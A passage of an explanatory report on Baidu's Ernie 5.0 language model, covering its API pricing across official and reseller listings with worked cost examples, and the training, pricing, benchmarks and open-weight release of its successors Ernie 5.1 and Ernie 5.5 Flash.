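| 302.AI, lower tier | November 2025 | $0.86 / $1.43 | ¥6 / ¥24, with an error | 7.00 |
| 302.AI, upper tier | November 2025 | $1.43 / $5.71 | ¥10 / ¥40 | 7.00 |
| ModelCompare | Undated | $0.84 / $3.37 | ¥6 / ¥24 | 7.12 |
| LLM Reference | June 2026 | $0.89 / $3.54 | ¥6 / ¥24 | 6.78 |
| AnotherWrapper | August 2026 | $1.40 / $5.60 | ¥10 / ¥40 | 7.14 |

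The 302.AI figures are what it lists as Baidu's official prices, before its own markup. Its lower output price of $1.43 is almost certainly a misprint, because ¥24 is $3.43 at 7 yuan to the dollar, and output costs four times as much as input in every other listing.

LLM Reference's price is higher evidently because the site converted Baidu's yuan prices at a rate that made the yuan worth more, 6.78 to the dollar, so it doesn't indicate an increase. The site's prices for Ernie 4.5 Turbo, $0.12 and $0.47, match that model's known prices of ¥0.80 and ¥3.20 at the same rate.

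AnotherWrapper's $1.40 is more ambiguous, because a price rise of two-thirds would produce the same figure. But 302.AI already listed that tier on a page dated 18 November 2025, two months before the official release. AnotherWrapper cites Baidu's international price page. ModelCompare's figures imply almost the same exchange rate, so the two sites may have copied different rows of the same price list in dollars.

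The January release therefore probably didn't change the price. The lower tier cost ¥6 and ¥24 at the preview and the same in June. The upper tier is less certain, because 302.AI could have edited its page after November and WCode's prices include a markup. For a developer about to spend a lot of money, Baidu's price page and the first invoice are more reliable sources.

### What a request cost

Suppose a developer sends Ernie 5.0 a report of 20,000 tokens and gets back a summary that uses 2,000. At the lower rates, the cost is

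20,000 × ¥6/1,000,000 + 2,000 × ¥24/1,000,000 = ¥0.12 + ¥0.048 = ¥0.168,

or about 2.4 US cents. A thousand such requests a day would cost ¥168.

For a report of 100,000 tokens and a summary of the same length, the upper rates apply:

100,000 × ¥10/1,000,000 + 2,000 × ¥40/1,000,000 = ¥1.00 + ¥0.08 = ¥1.08.

The input is five times as long, but the request costs more than six times as much.

This assumes that passing 32K input tokens changes the price of the whole request, as the listings suggest. They define each tier by input length but also give it its own output rate, which makes most sense if Qianfan assigns each request to a tier and charges all its tokens at that tier's rates. Anthropic states this rule explicitly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where every token is charged at a higher rate if the request has more than 200,000 input tokens.

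Alternatively, Baidu may charge the higher input rate only for tokens beyond the first 32,000. The long request would then cost between ¥0.92 and ¥0.95, depending on the output rate.

If the higher tier's rates apply to the whole request, the price jumps at the boundary. With 2,000 tokens of output, a request with exactly 32,000 tokens of input costs ¥0.24, and one more input token raises that to ¥0.40. (Baidu may count 32K as 32,768, which would move the boundary slightly.) A long chat can cross the boundary without the user noticing, because the program resends the earlier messages with each new one.

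Developers can sometimes avoid the upper tier by splitting a document. Four requests with 25,000 tokens of input and 500 of output each would cost ¥0.648 in total, 40% less than the single long request. But each request would contain only part of the document, which is fine for translating a manual but risky for finding contradictions between the first and last chapters of a contract.

### Paying for reasoning

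Ernie 5.0's thinking versions are reasoning models, and the tokens they use for reasoning count as output, so developers can be billed for many more output tokens than the answer contains.

In WCode's sample, a user sends the model the greeting 你好 ("hello"). The model uses 483 output tokens, of which 308 (64%) are reasoning. It drafts a long introduction of itself in the reasoning, then writes much the same introduction as its answer. At Baidu's lower rates, the exchange would cost a little over 0.01 yuan, almost all of it for output.

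The greeting shows why an estimate based on the visible text can be far too low, though one greeting is weak evidence about the average task. If the summary in the earlier examples had the same proportion of reasoning, only about 725 of its 2,000 output tokens would be visible text.

Developers can usually set a maximum number of output tokens. Without a limit, a response that used all 65,536 tokens would cost ¥1.57 in the lower tier and ¥2.62 in the upper one. But a limit set too low can stop the model while it is still reasoning, so the customer pays for the tokens used without getting an answer.

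### Ernie 4.5 and the competition

Ernie 5.0 was expensive by Baidu's standards. At the lower rates, it cost 7.5 times as much per token as Ernie 4.5 Turbo. It also cost 1.5 times as much as the original Ernie 4.5, whose price works out at ¥4 and ¥16 based on LLM Reference's figures. In 2026 it was still the most expensive Ernie model on that list, costing more than its successor, Ernie 5.1.

Alibaba, a Chinese competitor, charged the same ¥6 and ¥24 for a Qwen3 programming model, according to VentureBeat. American models mostly cost more per token. The table shows what the two worked examples would cost at late-2025 prices, the closest available to the January release. The Ernie 5.0 figures use dollar rates from ModelCompare and AnotherWrapper.

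| Model | Input / output per million tokens | 20,000 in, 2,000 out | 100,000 in, 2,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | $0.11 / $0.45 | 0.3 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Ernie 5.0 | $0.84 / $3.37, then $1.40 / $5.60 | 2.4 cents | 15.1 cents |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 / $10.00 | 4.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 / $10.00 | 4.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3.00 / $15.00 | 9.0 cents | 33.0 cents |

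Ernie 5.0 costs about half as much as GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro for the shorter request, but slightly more than either for the longer one. VentureBeat's table comparing Ernie with American models lists only Ernie's lower price tier, so it makes Ernie look cheaper than it was for long documents. Gemini's price also rises for long inputs, but only above 200,000 tokens, which is more than Ernie 5.0 can accept.

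Even in the upper tier, Ernie's output is much cheaper than GPT-5.1's, so Ernie costs less overall when answers are long. With 100,000 tokens of input, Ernie becomes cheaper once the output passes about 3,400 tokens.

These comparisons also assume that every model uses the same number of tokens for the same job, but each company splits text into tokens differently, and some models reason at greater length. A developer choosing on price would learn more by running a few dozen real tasks through each model and comparing the bills.

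### Discounts

AI providers commonly offer two kinds of discount. With caching, they charge less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a manual at the start of every question, because they can reuse earlier computation. With batch processing, they charge less if the customer accepts a delay.

Qianfan can cache text at the start of a prompt, and a Baidu guide lists the models that support this. It is unclear whether Ernie 5.0 is on the list. AnotherWrapper says that caching, batch requests and volume discounts can reduce the bill, but it gives no Ernie rates for them, and its wording would fit almost any model. LLM Reference shows cached and batch prices where it has them, but shows neither for Ernie 5.0.

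A caching discount could have saved developers a lot, because input accounts for ¥0.12 of the ¥0.168 in the shorter worked example, or 71%. If a thousand customers asked about the same 20,000-token manual, the shop would pay full price for the manual each time without such a discount. Unless a discount is confirmed, a developer should budget for the full price.

### Buying through a reseller

At least three resellers listed Ernie 5.0: 302.AI, WCode and AI/ML API. These companies buy access to many models and sell it through a single account and key, which can suit a developer who doesn't want a Baidu account or who switches between models often.

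302.AI adds 10% to what it lists as Baidu's price. WCode adds about 4% in the lower tier. In the upper tier, it adds 5% to the input price and nothing to the output price.

AI/ML API lists $1.2298 for input and $2.0449 for output. Both figures are exactly 30% above 302.AI's resale prices, including the output price that 302.AI appears to have got wrong, so AI/ML API has probably repeated the error. If the two companies really charge these amounts, their output costs much less than Baidu's own, but customers are more likely to be billed a different price.

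AI/ML API also advertises the preview at "$0.0936 per input / $0.3718 per output" but doesn't give a unit. If the prices are per million tokens, they are about a ninth of Baidu's, which is hard to believe.

A reseller's limits may differ from Baidu's too. WCode's sample configuration for OpenClaw accepts only text and caps answers at 8,192 tokens, an eighth of the maximum listed on LLM Reference. Developers can change the cap, but someone who copied the sample might wrongly conclude that Ernie 5.0 couldn't write long answers or read pictures. Every prompt also passes through the reseller, so a company with confidential documents has to trust one more business with them.

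## Is Ernie 5.0 still offered, and what has followed it?

Ernie 5.0 was probably still available in November 2026, at least to developers, but the evidence is limited. By then Baidu had released two cheaper successors. Ernie 5.1, from May 2026, is a smaller model that Baidu extracted from Ernie 5.0 and also kept closed. Ernie 5.5 Flash, from November, is smaller still, and anyone can download it. Neither seems to handle all four media, so they don't fully replace Ernie 5.0.

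### Was Ernie 5.0 still available?

Baidu was still presenting Ernie 5.0 as part of its range in November 2026. The menu at the top of its *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), a 5 November post on the chatbot's website, lists Ernie 5.0 alongside 5.5 Flash Base, 5.1 and 4.5. The entries link to pages about the models, not to a chat window, so visitors may not have been able to select Ernie 5.0 in the chatbot. It is also unclear which model the Ernie app used by then.

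The evidence for Qianfan is more direct but older. LLM Reference listed Ernie 5.0 there in May, and AnotherWrapper still gave a price for it in August. Baidu does not appear to have announced a withdrawal, and it had a practical reason to keep the model. Ernie 5.1 works only with text, according to *Baidu ERNIE 5.1*, a guide on the blog of the software company Codersera. It advised developers who needed images or audio to use Ernie 5.0 or add a separate model.

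The status of the preview name, "ernie-5.0-thinking-preview", is less clear. The reseller 302.AI still listed it in July 2026, at $0.946 for input and $1.573 for output, but the output price repeats the apparent misprint from November 2025, so the reseller may not have updated the page. A late-August copy of Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* shows no companies offering the preview through an API, though this doesn't prove that it was withdrawn. A developer starting a project in late 2026 would have been safer using the plain name, "ernie-5.0".

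### Ernie 5.1

Sources differ on whether Ernie 5.1 was released on 8 or 9 May 2026. The web address of Baidu's announcement contains "0508", which supports 8 May.

The new model has about a third as many parameters as Ernie 5.0 and half as many active ones. Baidu didn't publish exact numbers, but these proportions give about 800 billion parameters, with at most 36 billion active for each token.

Baidu derived Ernie 5.1 from Ernie 5.0 by elastic training, which prepares a network to work with some of its parts removed. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* reported that Baidu chose what it considered the best configuration from the family of smaller networks inside Ernie 5.0. It is unclear whether this was the same configuration as the reduced experimental model in the technical report, which had similar proportions.

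### What the 6% is measured against

Baidu said that pre-training Ernie 5.1 cost only 6% as much as pre-training other companies' models "of similar scale", according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026). Pre-training is the first and normally most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. The comparison is not with Ernie 5.0, and none of the reports names the other models or explains how Baidu estimated their costs.

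The 6% figure is low because Baidu had already done the heavy computation when it trained Ernie 5.0, as The Decoder pointed out. The figure evidently leaves that computation out.

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Suppose that training a model the size of Ernie 5.1 from scratch takes 100 units of computation. Ernie 5.0 has twice as many active parameters, so it would take about 200 units on the same data. Training both separately would take about 300 units, while training Ernie 5.0 and extracting Ernie 5.1 from it would take about 206. That saves about 31% across the two models, which is substantial but far less than 94%.

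A company that needed only the smaller model would save nothing this way, because it would have to train the larger one first.

### How Baidu trained and priced Ernie 5.1

Baidu put much of its effort into the later stages of training. It found that teaching a model several skills at once could improve one and weaken another, so it trained separate specialist models for code, reasoning and agent tasks. These are complete models, unlike the small "experts" inside a mixture of experts. A single student model then wrote its own answers and learned from how each specialist would have continued them. The Decoder reported that this tended to make the answers too polished and too similar, so Baidu added a final round of reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation and creative writing.

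LMArena's users ranked Ernie 5.1 fourth at answering questions using web search, with 1,223 points, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In Baidu's own tests, Ernie 5.1 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on some agent tasks and scored 99.6 with tools on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 99.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ernie 5.1 cost $0.59 per million input tokens and $2.65 per million output tokens on Qianfan, according to LLM Reference's *ERNIE 5.1 on Baidu Qianfan* (2026). That is ¥4 and ¥18 at the exchange rate that fits the site's other Baidu prices, making input a third cheaper and output a quarter cheaper than at Ernie 5.0's lower rate. The site lists no higher rate for long inputs, but Ernie 5.1 may still have one, since the site also left out Ernie 5.0's. The context and output length limits were the same as Ernie 5.0's.

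### Ernie 5.5 Flash

Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash in three steps in November 2026:

- **5 November:** Baidu published the weights of the base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which had completed only pre-training.
- **11 November:** Baidu opened API access on Qianfan to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a version with further training.
- **24 November:** Baidu published the weights of the preview as well.

Both versions have 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for each token. Baidu trained the base model from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens, so it isn't another part of Ernie 5.0.

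| Model | Parameters (active) | Context window | Input / output per million tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 5.0 | 2.4 trillion (under 72 billion) | 128,000 | ¥6 / ¥24 for shorter inputs | Closed |
| Ernie 5.1 | About 800 billion (at most 36 billion) | 128,000 | About ¥4 / ¥18 | Closed |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | 280 billion (14 billion) | 1 million | ¥2 / ¥8 at busy times, ¥1 / ¥4 at quiet times | Open |

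The million-token window is almost eight times as long as Ernie 5.0's. Long inputs take a lot of memory because a model normally stores information about every earlier token in each of its layers. Ernie 5.5 Flash has 43 layers, and only six of them keep a separate entry for each token. The other 37 compress every 128 tokens into one entry, apart from a short stretch of recent text. For a million tokens, the six layers store six million entries and the other 37 store about 290,000 in total, compared with 43 million across all layers without compression. The entries differ in size, so the memory saving won't exactly match the reduction in entries, but it is clearly large.

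But Baidu trained the base model on sequences of at most 128,000 tokens, so developers with much longer documents should check how well the model finds details in them.

The prices in the table come from TMTPost's *百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布，总参数2800亿，支持100万token上下文*, which also reported that Baidu was temporarily charging half price. With the discount, quiet-time use cost a twelfth of Ernie 5.0's lower rate. Even at the full busy-time price, a request with 100,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost about ¥0.22, compared with ¥1.08 for Ernie 5.0.

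The preview was also fast, producing more than 200 tokens a second for a single user on Qianfan, according to *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. ERNIE Evolve, an automated research system at Baidu, contributed to this speed. It spent about 168 hours looking for ways to run the model faster on Baidu's Kunlun P800 chips, and in one setup raised the speed to 6.2 times the starting level.

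### How does it compare with Ernie 5.0?

Baidu aimed the preview at coding, 3D modelling, office work and content creation. In one of its demonstrations, the model worked for 11 hours to build a martial arts game in Unreal Engine. Leiphone tried a smaller task, a cartoon rhythm game, and had a working version after several rounds and about seven and a half minutes. Leiphone cautioned that one example couldn't show how reliable the model was.

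No published test seems to compare the finished Ernie 5.5 Flash with Ernie 5.0, but the base model's scores give a rough idea. On the programming test MBPP+, it scored 81.5, according to ChinaTechNews, a point below the finished Ernie 5.0. On HumanEval+ it was well behind, with 82.3 against 94.48. The base model was at a disadvantage in both comparisons because it hadn't yet had its later training.

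ChinaTechNews also reported that the base model scored slightly lower than a comparable DeepSeek model on SimpleQA, the factual test on which Ernie 5.0 did well. Ernie 5.0 has about eight times as many parameters, so it may still be the better choice for questions that rely on memory.

Ernie 5.5 Flash also seems to be mainly a text model. It made its demonstration videos by writing code and calling other software. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) describes one in which it planned the scenes and camera movements in the 3D program Blender, and a separate video model produced the final footage. Relying on outside generators is closer to the approach Baidu criticised when it launched Ernie 5.0, though this may have been necessary to keep the model small and cheap. It is unclear whether Baidu plans a full-size Ernie 5.5.

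### From closed to open weights

Ernie 5.0's weights were apparently still not public in November 2026. Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows Baidu's collections of downloadable models from early that month. They include Ernie 4.5 and Ernie 5.5 Flash but not Ernie 5.0 or 5.1. A company can upload a model without adding it to a collection, but Baidu is very unlikely to have released a 2.4-trillion-parameter model without announcing it.

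Robin Li had long argued for closed models. ChinaTechNews doesn't say when or where he used the phrase "wealth trap", but according to its summary, he thought only proprietary models could succeed commercially. The worry is that once a company publishes a model's weights, other cloud providers can usually sell access to it without having paid for the training.

The argument is weaker when competitors give away models that are nearly as good, because developers then have little reason to depend on a closed model unless it is much better or cheaper to run. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were giving away such models, and the observers cited by ChinaTechNews saw Baidu's change of policy as a response.

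Baidu gave a different reason in its post of 5 November, saying it wanted to spare developers the cost of large-scale pre-training so that they could spend their resources on the abilities they cared about. The two explanations are compatible, since developers who build on Ernie may later become Baidu cloud customers.

A new head of research may also have helped. Sun Tianxiang, who had led the development of MOSS, an early open-source Chinese chatbot model, took charge of Baidu's foundation model research in July 2026. Leiphone counted the November releases among his first results, but didn't credit him with the decision to publish the weights.

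Baidu had already opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, so ChinaTechNews oversimplified when it called the release of Ernie 5.5 Flash a strategic reversal. Flash is also the smallest of Baidu's fifth-generation models, and the company has so far kept the two larger ones, Ernie 5.0 and 5.1, closed. Its decision on a future flagship would better show whether Li has changed his mind.

### What developers gained

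The two downloads have different licences. Baidu published the preview under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. For the base model, Baidu wrote its own licence, the "ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0", according to TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). A company should read that agreement before building a product on the base model, even though ChinaTechNews described it as an open-source licence.

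Developers who have the weights can keep using one version for as long as it is useful, whereas Baidu can change which model a name refers to on Qianfan. They can also train the model further on their own data or, if they start from the base model, choose all the later training themselves.

For companies outside China, where the model runs may matter more. Codersera warned that Qianfan processed requests in Chinese data centres, responded more slowly to users in Europe and North America, and often required a mainland Chinese phone number to open an account. A company that runs Ernie 5.5 Flash on its own machines avoids these problems and keeps its confidential documents under its control.

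Baidu published the base weights in FP8, which makes them about 280 gigabytes, so they would barely fit on four processors with 80 gigabytes each. Ernie 5.0 would need 30 such processors by the same measure. A company that runs the model itself has to pay for its processors even when nobody is using them, so Qianfan would almost certainly be cheaper for occasional work.

### Back to the top tier?

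On Baidu's earnings call in August 2026, management said that Ernie would return to the top tier of AI, according to TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026). TechNode noted that this was a target Baidu hadn't yet reached. The word "return" implies that management thought Ernie had fallen out of that tier.

In January, Ernie 5.0 ranked eighth on LMArena's text ranking and first among Chinese models. By May, the preview of Ernie 5.1 had a higher score, 1,476 points to Ernie 5.0's 1,460, but ranked only 13th. The leader, Claude Opus 4.7 (Thinking), had 1,503. By LMArena's formula, users would still prefer Ernie 5.1's answer to Claude's about 46% of the time. Ernie was one of more than a dozen models close to the best in ordinary conversation.

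Ernie 5.5 Flash scored 1,668 points in LMArena's web development ranking, which uses its own scale. 紫牛新闻's *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026) put it second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones, behind larger models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. That is a strong result for a model with 14 billion active parameters. Baidu ranked higher among Chinese developers in January, but that was in the general text ranking, which measures something different.
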